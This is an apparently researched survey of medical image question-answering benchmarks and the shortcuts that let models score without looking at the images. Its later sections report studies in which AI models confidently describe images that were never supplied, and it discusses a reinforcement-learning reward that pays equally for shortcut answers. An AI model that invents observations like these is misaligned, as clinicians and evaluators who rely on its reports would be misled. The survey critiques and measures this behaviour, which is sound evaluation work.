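Unlike VQA-RAD, SLAKE has no test images that also appear in its training or validation sets. Hong and colleagues count 96 test images and 546 training and validation images, which add up to the dataset's total of 642.

SLAKE resembles published figures more closely than VQA-RAD does. With one image encoder, Xu and colleagues found an extremely close match in PubMed Central for 19.8% of SLAKE's test images. With a more discriminating encoder, they found one for 4.2%. When they inspected the flagged pairs, they saw the same kind of scan from the same angle, but of different patients. Chest X-rays look much alike, so these matches suggest that models have trained on similar images, not that they have memorized SLAKE's.

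### PathVQA's automatic questions

He et al. used a program to generate PathVQA's questions from the captions of pathology images, rather than having clinicians write them. This let them make more than nine times as many questions as VQA-RAD has. For example, a program could turn the invented caption "The kidney tubules are dilated and lined by flattened cells" into "What are the kidney tubules lined by?", with the answer "flattened cells", or into "Are the kidney tubules dilated?", with the answer "yes".

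A question made by removing a phrase from a caption keeps the rest of the sentence, which narrows the answer. Textbook captions describe typical cases, so general knowledge of the disease may supply the missing phrase, and a language model trained on the textbook may have memorized it. To create a question whose answer is "no", a program has to make the caption false, and a careless change can produce a statement that no pathologist would believe of any slide.

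Captions can also mention things that the picture doesn't show, and questions about those things can't be answered from the image. Lau and colleagues had already found problems with this method in a 2018 radiology dataset for a public competition called ImageCLEF, whose questions were also generated from captions. Some made so little sense that a human reader could not understand them. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report*, the MedGemma developers left PathVQA out of their training data because they and others had identified potential quality problems in it.

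PathVQA's training, validation and test sets have 2,599, 832 and 858 images, by Hong and colleagues' count. These add up to the 4,289 images that have questions, so no image appears in more than one set. Hong and colleagues trained 11 models on PathVQA, which scored between 83% and 90% on the closed-ended questions, which make up half the total, and between 10% and 37% on the open-ended ones. One of the smallest, with about 15 million parameters, scored 83.4% and 13.1%. Something in the yes/no questions is evidently easy to learn, but it could be in the wording or in the images, and we can't tell which by reading the dataset.

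### Cues that a model may not use

Models don't always use the cues in a dataset, and MCB seems to have missed some. On the closed-ended questions about size in VQA-RAD's test set, always answering "yes" would have scored 15 out of 26, and MCB scored 13. MCB also answered "calcifications" to a question about bright lesions at the edges of the aorta, but "ribs" to a rephrased version about "hyperintensities surrounding the aorta", although both versions contain almost the same hint.

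Inspection can also miss cues that a model uses. Asadi and colleagues found that recent models keep much of their accuracy on VQA-RAD without the images, and they argue that some of the patterns behind such results are too subtle for people to find by reading the questions. A list of visible cues therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on how much a model gains from shortcuts.

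## How OmniMedVQA was built and what its format gives away

OmniMedVQA takes classification datasets, in which every image already has a label such as the name of a disease, and turns the labels into multiple-choice questions. Nobody wrote the questions for individual images, so their wording cannot reveal what a question writer saw, as it sometimes does in VQA-RAD, where trainees wrote the questions while looking at the images. Cues can still come from the choice of datasets, the short lists of labels in some of them, and the wrong options, which a language model wrote.

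### From labels to questions

Anyone can download 42 of the 73 classification datasets that Hu and colleagues collected. RadImageNet, a collection of 1.35 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images, supplies 56,697 of the questions, or 44%. Some imaging types come from a single dataset. All 10,991 ultrasound questions are from RadImageNet, and all 9,785 infrared questions are from MRL Eye, a set of eye pictures. A model that recognizes one of these imaging types can therefore identify the source dataset, and so which answers are possible.

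The researchers then wrote question templates for each dataset. Some ask for the label, usually a diagnosis, and others ask about something that many or all of the images share. For a set of CT scans from COVID-19 research, their examples are "What is the modality of the image?" and "What is the abnormal organ in the picture?" The first has the same answer for every image in that set, and the second probably does too.

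Hu and colleagues used a smaller share of the images for templates that fit many images, so that the largest datasets wouldn't dominate the benchmark. RadImageNet still does, even though they used only about 4% of its images. They charted the answers for three question types and concluded that there was no significant bias. But the charts pool all the datasets, so the answers to a particular question could be lopsided even if the pooled answers look balanced.

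OpenAI's GPT-3.5 then reworded each question without changing its meaning and wrote the wrong options. Questions with two options are yes/no questions, and the few with three options are mostly about how severe a lesion is. Finally, people inspected the items, but the paper does not report how many they checked, changed or threw out.

| Question type | Questions | Share of total | Chance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
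| Disease diagnosis | 73,455 | 57% | 28.4% |
| Anatomy identification | 20,330 | 16% | 25.8% |
| Modality recognition (imaging type) | 19,427 | 15% | 25.0% |
| Other biological attributes | 12,162 | 10% | 37.5% |
| Lesion grading | 2,621 | 2% | 25.4% |
| All | 127,995 | 100% | 28.3% |

The overall chance rate of 28.3% means that at most about 13% of the questions have two options, and nearly all the others have four.

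The paper's supplement lists ten datasets under the wrong imaging type, including nine sets of microscope images under MRI. The published totals for each type add up only if these datasets are counted under their correct types, so the mistake is probably in the list and not in the questions.

### One item from label to finished question

One of the 73 sources is MAlig Lymph, a dataset of lymphoma images covering three diseases. The table shows the process for one of these images. The template and answer are from Hu and colleagues, but the reworded question and wrong options are invented for illustration.

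| Step | What the item looks like | Cue that can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | An image labeled chronic lymphocytic leukemia | Only three diagnoses are ever correct for this dataset |
| Template | "What is the specific diagnosis for the cancer cells in this image?" | The question reveals that the cells are cancerous |
| Rewording | "Which type of cancer do the cells in this picture show?" | The phrasing may be typical of one dataset |
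| Wrong options | Asthma, osteoarthritis, follicular lymphoma | Two of the options are not cancers |

Someone who can't see the image can rule out asthma and osteoarthritis, which raises the chance of guessing correctly from one in four to one in two.

The short list of labels is another cue, even when every option is a plausible cancer. The list has only three labels, so if this item has four options, at least one comes from outside it. A model that has learned the list from other questions can rule out that option and guess correctly a third of the time. If GPT-3.5 made up all three wrong options without using the list, only the correct one is left.

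The correct option comes from a dataset's label, while GPT-3.5 wrote the wrong ones. Any consistent difference in style, such as a preference for more common disease names, could help a model tell them apart.

*Med-R1* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a medical VLM, reproduces an item from OmniMedVQA. The image is a CT scan of the abdomen, the question asks for the specific abnormality, and the options are pneumonia, sinusitis, urolithiasis (stones in the urinary tract) and osteoporosis. The wording gives little help without the image. With the image, the item can be answered by recognizing the abdomen, without finding a stone, because pneumonia is in the lungs, sinusitis is in the face, and osteoporosis is a disease of bone. The item therefore tests anatomy, although it counts as disease diagnosis. The Med-R1 model picked the correct option even though it wrote in its reasoning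 that the abnormality was "not immediately clear" from the image.

### Two scoring rules that disagree

Hu and colleagues scored 12 models by reply similarity and by option likelihood, and both methods can raise or lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to the image.

The similarity rule always assigns an option, even to an uninformative reply, so a model that answers "I cannot tell" to every question will score roughly at chance. The rule can also mark a correct reply wrong. "The patient has a kidney stone" means much the same as "urolithiasis", but the two share no words, so a measure based on spelling may pick another option.

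The likelihood rule is sensitive to the wording of the options. A language model computes the probability of a phrase by multiplying the probabilities of its successive parts. Suppose it gives "chronic" a probability of 0.02, "lymphocytic" 0.5 after that, and "leukemia" 0.9 after both. The whole phrase gets 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.009, so a one-word option such as "lymphoma", with a probability of 0.03, would be chosen over it. Correcting for length by taking the geometric mean per word would give the longer phrase about 0.21 and change the answer, even though the model and the image are the same. Hu and colleagues describe their score as a likelihood and do not mention a correction for length.

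The two rules gave very different results for some models:

| Model | Questions | Similarity rule | Likelihood rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | All | 50.7% | 33.4% |
| BLIP-2 | Ultrasound | 37.3% | 81.8% |
| BLIP-2 | Photographs of the retina | 57.7% | 20.0% |
| mPLUG-Owl | Lesion grading | 38.5% | 77.0% |
| LLaVA | MRI | 27.0% | 4.7% |

LLaVA answered only 4.7% of the 32,705 MRI questions correctly. A model that knows nothing about MRI should get about a quarter of them right, so LLaVA consistently preferred the wrong options. The wording of the options is an obvious possible explanation, though the scores do not prove it. On the whole benchmark, seven of the 12 models scored below random guessing under the likelihood rule.

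BLIP-2 has no special medical training, so its score of 81.8% on ultrasound is also surprising. All of the ultrasound questions come from RadImageNet, and a model that prefers a few of its label names could score this high without using the images. A run without images would test this, but Hu and colleagues do not report one for any model.

The OmniMedVQA paper called the benchmark "extremely challenging" because most models barely beat random guessing. Those low scores show that the models could not reliably find the answers, either from the images or through shortcuts, but they don't show that the answers depend on the images.

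### Measurements on OmniMedVQA itself

Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Modalens*, ran 427 OmniMedVQA questions with and without images. The chance rate was 25%. Accuracy was 57.6% with the image and the question, 54.3% with the question only, 50.8% with the image only, and 51.5% with neither, presumably from the options alone.

The options alone yielded about 220 correct answers, compared with 107 expected from guessing. Adding the question raised this to about 232, and adding the image raised it to 246. The gain from the image is within the margin of error for a sample this small, nearly five percentage points either way, but the gap between the options-only score and chance is far outside it.

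But the sample does not represent the whole benchmark, because anatomy questions seem to make up most of the sample, whereas 57% of OmniMedVQA is diagnosis. Replacing the image with another one lowered accuracy on disease diagnosis by 65.4 points and had no effect on anatomy questions, so the pooled figures probably understate how much the full benchmark depends on images. Still, they show that for at least some questions, the options reveal a lot about the correct answer.

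In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) had three board-certified clinicians rate OmniMedVQA on each of ten criteria, including how many steps of reasoning the questions need, how closely one must look at the image and whether one could answer without it. The benchmark scored low on both reasoning and visual demands. A low visual rating may mean only that a glance at the image is enough, so it is weaker evidence than a text-only run. Gu and colleagues also ran experiments with images removed, but on other benchmarks.

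The models' scores fit the clinicians' ratings. GPT-5 got 87.4% on OmniMedVQA, 67.9% on VQA-RAD and 58.9% on PMC-VQA. Letting OpenAI's o3 reason for longer improved its OmniMedVQA score only slightly.

The answer options matter particularly for RadImageNet questions, which make up a large share of the benchmark. Several VLMs scored 2–10% without the image on the open-ended questions in *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a newer question set for CT and MRI scans. Those questions differ from OmniMedVQA's in more than format, so the comparison is loose.

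Nobody appears to have published an audit of how often each answer letter is correct in OmniMedVQA, whether its correct options tend to be longer than the wrong ones, or how many of its items have a wrong answer key or more than one correct option. Option length and position can change scores on other benchmarks, and the way OmniMedVQA was built leaves room for both problems, as well as for label errors. A mistake in a source dataset would pass into the question, and GPT-3.5 could have written a "wrong" option that is also correct, such as a synonym of the label.

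### Training and testing on the same source datasets

Hu and colleagues designed OmniMedVQA as a test, but later teams also train on it. Lai and colleagues split the publicly available part, which has 88,996 questions on 82,059 images, into 80% for training and 20% for testing. Others have followed, including Xi, Hu and colleagues (2026) in *MedLVR*. *MedGR²* (2025) compares several models fine-tuned on an OmniMedVQA training split.

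Med-R1 learns by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and gets a reward for good ones. Lai and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning makes models memorize shortcuts and that reinforcement learning encourages more general reasoning. But Med-R1 gets its accuracy reward whenever its letter matches the answer key, so it gets the same reward for reaching the right letter by a shortcut as for reading the scan correctly.

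The team trained a separate version of the model on each of eight imaging types and tested every version on all eight. Each version scored between 92% and 99.9% on the type it was trained on. A variant that answers without writing out its reasoning scored 100% on ultrasound and on OCT, a kind of retinal scan. These scores are hard to accept as a measure of diagnostic skill, because even the two radiologists in Lotfinia and colleagues' study sometimes disagreed on yes/no questions about chest X-rays.

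More surprisingly, the versions also did well on imaging types they had not trained on, averaging about 66%. Lai and colleagues report an overall average of 69.91%, a gain of 29.94% over the base model, which puts the base model at about 40% if they mean percentage points. The version trained only on close-up skin images scored 67% on MRI. Skin images teach a model little about MRI, so some of the gain must come from elsewhere. The model may have learned to answer in the required format, or it may have learned what GPT-3.5's wrong options look like. A text-only run before and after training could separate these explanations.

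How much the split leaks from the test set into training depends on how the researchers made it, and they report only the 80/20 ratio. If they assigned questions at random, at most about one test question in eight would share its image with a training question, because there are only 6,937 more questions than images. That is much less than in VQA-RAD's official split. However, neighboring slices from one patient's CT or MRI scan could also end up in both the training and test sets.

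The main problem with a random split, which removing shared images would not solve, is that it puts questions from the same datasets in both the training and test sets. The test questions then use the templates and label lists that the model saw in training, and their wrong options were written by the same author.

Cheng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Immediate and Prospective Credit Assignment*, made a stricter split by removing every training question that had the same image as a test question, or the same group identifier supplied with the dataset. Their test set has 8,924 questions, 8,245 of them with four options, and a chance rate of 26.9%. It contains 8,219 image files but only 8,160 different images, so some images appear under more than one file name, and a split by file name would miss these duplicates.

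Qwen3-VL-4B, a general-purpose VLM, scored 72.7% on this test set without training on OmniMedVQA. Med-R1 scored 75.7%, although it may have trained on some of the same questions. Cheng and colleagues then trained the Qwen model on 5,171 questions from OmniMedVQA and 5,000 from PMC-VQA, and its OmniMedVQA score rose 17.6 points to 90.3%. Its score rose 10.5 points on PMC-VQA and between 3.8 and 7.2 points on four benchmarks it had not trained on.

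The smaller gains elsewhere suggest that much of what the model learned is specific to OmniMedVQA. It may have learned to read the kinds of images in the source datasets, or it may have become familiar with their labels and with GPT-3.5's options. A split that keeps whole source datasets out of training would also keep out their label lists, but GPT-3.5 would still have written the wrong options in both the training and test questions. *Separating Capability from Confidence* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by training on SLAKE alone and using 920 OmniMedVQA questions only for testing.

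### How PMC-VQA's makers screened their questions

PMC-VQA's questions are also machine-written, but from the captions of figures in biomedical articles. Zhang and colleagues gave ChatGPT 381,000 captions and asked for five questions about each, with one correct and three wrong options. This produced 1,497,808 questions. ChatGPT received only the captions, so it could not check whether a question required the figure. One question was which type of MRI sequence shows a high signal in marrow edema, which a radiologist can answer from memory.

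The team therefore split the questions into two halves and trained a text-only model, LLaMA-7B, on one half to answer the other, so that it never answered a question it had trained on. The model answered each question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the team dropped the question if the model was right three times. This removed 649,375 questions, or 43%.

Not all of the removed questions had a cue. A model that guesses among four options gets at least three out of five right about 10% of the time, so the screen would have removed about a tenth of the questions even if none could be answered from the text. The other 33 percentage points are a sign of how often machine-written questions can be answered without the image. The screen also lets weaker cues through, because a question that the model gets right 40% of the time, well above the chance rate of 25%, survives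 about two times in three.

A second filter targeted questions that depend on facts found only in the caption, such as how many patients were in a certain group. The researchers labeled 2,192 questions by hand and trained a classifier on most of them. The classifier was 82% accurate on the rest, and filtering with it left 226,946 questions. To build the final test set of 2,000 questions, they checked a sample by hand for whether each question related to the image and whether the wrong options were hard enough to prevent guessing.

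On this test set, LLaMA without the images got 30.8%, about what one would get by always answering B. The team had used the same kind of model to remove the questions it could answer, so this result is not an independent check. GPT-4 had no part in the screening, so its results are better evidence. It got 25.7% without the images and 89.3% when it could read the original captions. The questions were therefore answerable with the right information, but their wording alone gave GPT-4 almost no help.

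The screen did not correct the uneven positions of the correct options. Zhang and colleagues had told ChatGPT to randomize them, but B is correct nearly twice as often as D. The screen could not detect this pattern because the options were shuffled for the screening model, which kept the model from using the pattern to answer.

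## What happens when the image is withheld

The most direct way to test whether models can use the cues in a dataset is to run a benchmark twice, once with the images and once without. Asadi and colleagues did this in March 2026 with four leading models from 2025: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

Three of their six benchmarks are medical. They used 430 yes/no questions from VQA-RAD in the replacement split. The other two medical benchmarks are MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA, which has 1,042 questions about microscope images. Questions in both have five answer options. The remaining three benchmarks are general. MMMU-Pro consists of exam questions from 30 academic subjects, and Video-MMMU and Video-MME consist of questions about videos.

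Both runs used the same prompts. The VQA-RAD prompt told the model that it was an expert radiologist, that it was getting a radiology image, and that it should base its answer on the visual evidence. In the second run, the researchers left out the image without telling the model.

Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones near the top. The researchers suggest that medical answers follow population statistics more closely than answers in other fields, so a model can learn more of them from text. But some of the difference between benchmarks comes from the measure itself.

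### The mirage score and the chance rate

Asadi and colleagues use the term "mirage" for a model's description of an image it never received. Their mirage score is a model's accuracy without the images divided by its accuracy with them. A model that gets 80% with the images and 60% without them has a mirage score of 75%.

The mirage score isn't adjusted for guessing. Suppose a model gets 80% on a yes/no benchmark with the images and has to guess without them. Guessing gets it 50%, so its mirage score is 50/80, or 62.5%. If the questions had five options and the model still got 80% with the images, guessing would get it 20% and its mirage score would be 25%. On a yes/no benchmark, a model that answers every question correctly with the images can't have a mirage score below 50% unless it does worse than chance without them.

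Subtracting the chance rate from both accuracies fixes this. If N is the accuracy without images, F the accuracy with them and c the chance rate, the share of above-chance accuracy that a model keeps is

(N − c) / (F − c)

Without images, the guessing model keeps 0% of its above-chance accuracy in both formats. A model that scores 80% with images and 60% without keeps 33% on a yes/no benchmark and 67% on one with five options, although its mirage score is 75% in both cases. Correcting for chance matters less when the mirage score is high. A model that scores 80% with images and 79.2% without on a yes/no benchmark has a mirage score of 99% and keeps 97% of its above-chance accuracy.

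Asadi and colleagues also report that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without the images exceeded the points that the images added, which is equivalent to a mirage score above 50%. On a yes/no benchmark, any model that guesses without the images and makes at least one mistake with them meets this condition. With five options, meeting it takes some skill, and by the counts later in the paper, not every model does. Gemini 3 Pro answered 758 of the 2,000 MedXpertQA-MM questions correctly without the images (37.9%) and 77.8% with them, so the images added 39.9 points.

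The table compares five models on MedXpertQA-MM, where random guessing would score 20%. The figures for the two smaller models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, come from Wang and colleagues.

| Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Above-chance accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 24.8% | 26.7% | 93% | 72% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.3% | 30.3% | 90% | 71% |
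| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |

GPT-5.4 nano has the highest mirage score even though it barely beats chance with or without the images. Its accuracy with the images was already so low that removing them could hardly reduce it. A high mirage score can therefore mean either that the questions can be answered from the text or that the model can't make use of the images. The correction helps, but it is unreliable when accuracy with the images is close to chance, because a difference of one or two points then changes the result a lot.

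Ahmed and colleagues' results left open how much useful information this benchmark's images contain. The images evidently contain a lot, since Gemini 3 Pro's score of 77.8% is almost 29 points higher than the table's best score without images.

Asadi and colleagues also report these counts for MicroVQA and MMMU-Pro, for every model except Claude Opus 4.5. Averaged over the three models, the mirage score is 63% on MedXpertQA-MM, 63% on MicroVQA and 64% on MMMU-Pro. By this measure, the two medical benchmarks with five options are no easier to answer without images than MMMU-Pro, the general benchmark. The high average for medical benchmarks probably comes largely from VQA-RAD, where random guessing gets half the answers right.

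### Open-ended questions

*RadImageNet-VQA* reports much less alarming results on VQA-RAD and SLAKE. Several VLMs answered between 11.5% and 33% of the questions correctly without the images. These figures appear to be for the open-ended questions.

A random guess at an open-ended question is rarely right, so 33% on these questions without the image shows more skill than 50% on yes/no questions. One open-ended question, "Where does the left renal vein connect to?", can be answered from knowledge of anatomy, because this vein drains into the inferior vena cava whichever slice the question refers to. Another asks which organ is part of the urinary system, which leaves little choice besides the kidneys and the bladder. The small version of MedGemma answered pneumonia to "What disease is shown on the right lung?" both with and without the image, presumably because pneumonia is a common answer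 to such questions.

The paper's own benchmark asks several kinds of questions about the same 1,000 CT and MRI images, which makes for a cleaner comparison of formats. Without the images, the models got about 25% of the four-option questions right, which is the chance rate, and 2–10% of the open-ended ones. The multiple-choice score is higher only because guessing works better. The format can therefore account for a gap of 15 points or more between two text-only scores, even when the text gives the models almost no help.

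The format probably also explains much of the gap between the two sets of VQA-RAD results, but we can't tell how much. Asadi and colleagues tested larger commercial models, used the replacement split, and named the dataset in the prompt, any of which could also have raised their scores. Running the same models with one prompt on the open-ended and closed-ended questions of one test set would show how much the format affects scores.

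A model can score near chance without the images by choosing the same answer almost every time, rather than guessing at random. Every multiple-choice question about disease in RadImageNet-VQA includes the option "no pathology seen", which is correct for the 28.1% of images that are normal. Without the images, MedGemma almost always chose this option, so it was right on nearly all the normal scans and wrong on nearly all the others. GPT-5 and another general-purpose model, InternVL3.5-14B, spread their answers over the options. If 70% of the scans had been normal, as they might be in a screening program, MedGemma would have scored about 70% by answering the same way.

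### Removing the image, the question or both

Wang and colleagues ran a larger test in September 2026 as part of their work on MedQA-MM, a benchmark they built to contain fewer shortcuts. They first examined 7,706 multiple-choice questions from six existing datasets. These are MedXpertQA-MM, the NEJM Image Challenge, a similar series of cases from the medical journal *JAMA*, image questions from the medical learning platform AMBOSS, the health and medicine part of the academic benchmark MMMU, and MedThinkVQA, whose cases often have several images. Random guessing would get an average of 22.1% right.

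The researchers gave each model four versions of every question. The averages cover 13 configurations of open models, counting a model's thinking and non-thinking modes separately.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Points above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Options only | 29.71% | 7.6 |
| Image and options | 43.84% | 21.7 |
| Question and options | 53.96% | 31.8 |
| Image, question and options | 62.63% | 40.5 |

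Without the images, the models kept 86% of their accuracy and 79% of their above-chance accuracy. Adding the images to the text raised accuracy by 8.7 points, or about 670 more correct answers per model.

Adding the images raised accuracy by 8.7 points when the model already had the question and options, but by 14.1 points when it had only the options. The gain is smaller with the question because the text and the image often point to the same answer. Suppose a question describes a heavy smoker who has lost weight and is coughing up blood, and the X-ray shows a mass in the lung. Either could lead a model to choose lung cancer, so removing only one would have little effect on accuracy. The 8.7-point gain therefore measures what the image adds to the text, not how much a model could learn from the image by itself.

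Accuracy is lower without the question than without the image, which shows that the question text matters more to the score. It doesn't show that a model is biased toward text over images, because an image and five options don't specify whether the task is to choose a diagnosis, the next treatment or the one false statement. A doctor would also do badly without the question.

The 62.63% average seems to describe a different set of configurations from the 13 open models that Wang and colleagues list individually. Those models average only 52.4% with full input. The conclusion is about the same for them, as they average 46.5% without the images and keep about 80% of their above-chance accuracy. The gain from the images varies greatly between models.

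| Model | Question and options | With the image added | Gain from the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 35.4% | 37.5% | 2.1 points |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 40.1% | 44.1% | 4.0 points |
| MedGemma-27B | 43.9% | 48.0% | 4.1 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 50.7% | 58.3% | 7.6 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 56.6% | 68.0% | 11.4 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.6% | 73.3% | 11.7 points |

Stronger models scored higher without the images and also gained more from seeing them. So text-only scores can rise from one generation of models to the next without the models depending less on images. MedGemma-27B, which Google built for medical use, gained only 4.1 points from the images, while the general-purpose Qwen model of the same size gained almost three times as much.

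Lotfinia and colleagues found something similar with chest X-rays. Text-only models were nearly as accurate as VLMs, but only models that used the image performed as well as radiologists.

### Board exams and doctors

The newest model in these experiments is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which Pokrywka and colleagues tested in 2026 on 286 five-option image questions from Polish specialist exams for doctors and dentists. When it could reason before answering, it got 67.8% without the images and 79.0% with them. With reasoning turned off, it got 62.9% without them and 78.0% with them. Reasoning helped more when the image was missing, as one would expect if the model was using it to work out what the text implied.

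The researchers judged how much each question depends on its image. For 15 questions, the text alone is enough, and 131 require both the text and the image. The remaining 140 are image-dominant, meaning their text has no substantial clinical information. The table shows how some of the models did on these 140 questions and on the other 146.

| Model | Image-dominant, without image | Image-dominant, with image | Others, without image | Others, with image |
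|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bielik-11B | 29.3% | 28.6% | 44.5% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 36.4% | 47.1% | 68.5% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 45.0% | 52.1% | 76.7% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (reasoning) | 54.3% | 73.6% | 80.8% | 84.2% |

The images helped GPT-5.6 Sol mainly where expected, adding 19 percentage points on the image-dominant questions and about three on the others. LLaVA-Bielik, a smaller VLM for Polish, did no better with the images than without them on the image-dominant questions. With only 140 questions, each score has a margin of error of about eight points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

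GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 54.3% without the images is surprising, because the question text supposedly contains little clinical information. The options explain part of the score, as in the head-injury question whose distractors agree with one another. Pokrywka and colleagues also gave GPT-5.6 Sol only the options from exam questions that never had an image. It answered 42.9% correctly, more than twice the chance rate. The models did about as well when given only the options from the image questions.

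Candidates who took these exams averaged about 70% both on the image questions and on a comparison set without images. But they always had the images for the image questions, so these scores can't show how much a doctor could work out from the text alone.

*Visual-textual integration in LLMs for medical diagnosis* compares physicians with older models. It reports that adding the images to the case descriptions raised accuracy from about 71% to 85% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, from about 60% to 67% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from about 40% to 79% for physicians. GPT-4o had less room to improve than the physicians, but the images also removed a smaller share of its errors, about half compared with almost two thirds. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share was less than a fifth.

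The physicians' score of 40% suggests that the text often left them in doubt. The models did much better with the same text, so a question that a model can answer without the image may still be hard for a doctor without it. Similarly, Buckley and colleagues' study of the NEJM Image Challenge found that longer case descriptions made models more accurate but not the people who took the quiz. This is probably because the models were trained on far more descriptions of rare diseases than any one reader has seen. Their text-only scores therefore reflect both flaws in the questions and actual medical knowledge, and the scores alone do not separate the two.

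### Telling the model that the image is missing

The result of a text-only run depends on what the prompt tells the model. Asadi and colleagues sent models 200 open-ended questions, such as what type of fracture an X-ray shows, without the images. GPT-5 judged whether each reply admitted that the image was missing or expressed any uncertainty. On average, the models confidently described an image more than 60% of the time. Adding the common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

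Models can describe a missing image in detail. When asked to identify the tissue in a microscope slide that was not provided, GPT-5 described kidney tissue with its filtering units and tubules, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle with branching fibers. Replies mentioned the missing image more often in the companies' chat products than through the programming interfaces that researchers use. But adding a line to the prompt stating that there was one attachment brought the made-up descriptions back.

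Asadi and colleagues reran GPT-5.1 on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro with a prompt that said the image had been removed and asked for the model's best guess and a reason. Accuracy was lower with this warning than without it on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, it fell in 23 of the 30 subjects and rose in five. On the medical benchmarks, it fell or stayed the same for every type of question.

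The researchers conclude that the model works in two ways. When it knows the image is missing, it reasons cautiously from what the question states. When it assumes there is an image, it also draws on patterns in the benchmark that people can't easily see, and makes up an image to fit the answer. This is possible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The new prompt both warned the model and asked for a reason, and a warning might just make a model less willing to commit to the most likely answer. They also tested only GPT-5.1 this way.

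Refusals can distort the results too. A model that would get 60% of the questions right if it always answered gets 30% if it declines half of them at random. In Lotfinia and colleagues' tests, one version of Gemma declined every question about chest X-ray findings when it got no image, so its accuracy was zero even though the text could have contained clues. On all three benchmarks for which Asadi and colleagues give counts, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro with the images and lower without them. The newer model may depend more on images, or it may be more likely to decline when one is missing. Reporting the share of refusals separately would distinguish these explanations.

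A text-only run gives a minimum for how much the text reveals, so benchmark makers who use such runs to find bad questions may miss some. MicroVQA excludes questions that models could guess without the image, but GPT-5.1 still answered 43.8% of the remaining ones correctly without it, against a chance rate of 20%. Pokrywka and colleagues did not tell their models that the images were missing, since telling them could affect the results.

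### Memorized questions

Contamination, where benchmark questions appear in a model's training data, could also let the model answer without the image, even when the wording contains no clues to the answer. Memory helps only on those questions, whereas any new model can exploit a clue in the wording. A new question of the same kind would therefore stop a model that relies on memory, but not one that relies on the wording.

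Contamination is plausible because most of these benchmarks are public. VQA-RAD's questions and answers, for example, have been online since 2018. Xu and colleagues' reassuring result for VQA-RAD doesn't rule out contamination here, because their search compared images, and a model without the image could benefit only from memorized text.

Asadi and colleagues found that telling Gemini 3 Pro which benchmark it was answering raised its accuracy without images on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. They attribute the gain to patterns that the model learned from the benchmarks' published questions, and possibly to leaked test questions. But a model can also infer from the name what kind of question to expect, which might help even if it had never seen one of the benchmark's questions. The prompts in the main experiment also named the benchmarks, so the mirage scores include any gain from naming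 them.

Pokrywka and colleagues tested for contamination by having a language model write several slightly different versions of each exam question and asking the tested model to pick out the original. Picking the original more often than chance suggests that the model has seen it before. The method gives a range for the share of contaminated questions, and the lower end corrects for lucky guesses. For the image questions, the range was 7.7–18.5% for GPT-5.4 nano, about 11% for Qwen3.6-27B and 15.4–29.0% for LLaVA-Bielik.

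The researchers call this contamination negligible. That seems generous for LLaVA-Bielik, although its text-only scores were low. They tested one model from each family, and for OpenAI they chose GPT-5.4 nano instead of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the best results without the images. The exam center publishes its past questions online, so GPT-5.6 Sol may have seen some of them. The questions cover sessions from 2023 to 2026, so comparing its scores on exams from before and after its training cutoff would be a better test.

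Memory can't be the whole explanation, because some questions can be answered from their text alone. Anyone who knows anatomy can answer the question about the renal vein. Asadi and colleagues also trained a text-only model on ReXVQA, starting from a language model released about nine months before the benchmark, and it beat VLMs that were given the images. GPT-5.1's accuracy also fell after the warning, which fits poorly with memory alone, since a model that had memorized an answer should still be able to give it after being told that the image was missing. None of these results shows how much of text-only accuracy comes from memory, and that share probably differs between models and benchmarks.

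## How well models trained without any images do

Testing an existing model without images shows how well it can answer from what it has already learned. But a model that wasn't trained on the benchmark hasn't learned how often "no" is correct there, or what the wrong options tend to look like. Researchers can teach a text-only model these patterns by training it on the benchmark's questions and answers, with the images removed, and then test it on questions it has not seen. If it scores well above chance, something in the text predicts the answers, whether or not a person reading the questions would notice it.

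In the earlier worked example, a model that always says "yes" gets 40 of the 100 questions right. A model trained on a few hundred similar questions could learn the usual answer to each type of question and get 76 right without learning any medicine.

The trained model's score, like an untrained model's, is only a minimum for how well the questions can be answered from the text alone, because a larger model or more training data might produce a higher score.

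### A text-only model for chest X-ray questions

ReXVQA suits this kind of test because it has 572,952 training questions, all written by the same language model. Pal and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o turn each radiology report into bullet points and then into questions with four options, without showing it the X-rays. About 36% of the questions ask what is present, 37% ask what is absent, and 21% ask for a likely diagnosis. The team added automatic checks to reject questions that an internet search could answer, but GPT-4o's writing habits can still make the answers to the remaining questions predictable.

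Asadi and colleagues used a single desktop machine to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of these questions without the images. The base model came out in September 2024, before ReXVQA existed, so it is unlikely to have seen the benchmark's questions beforehand.

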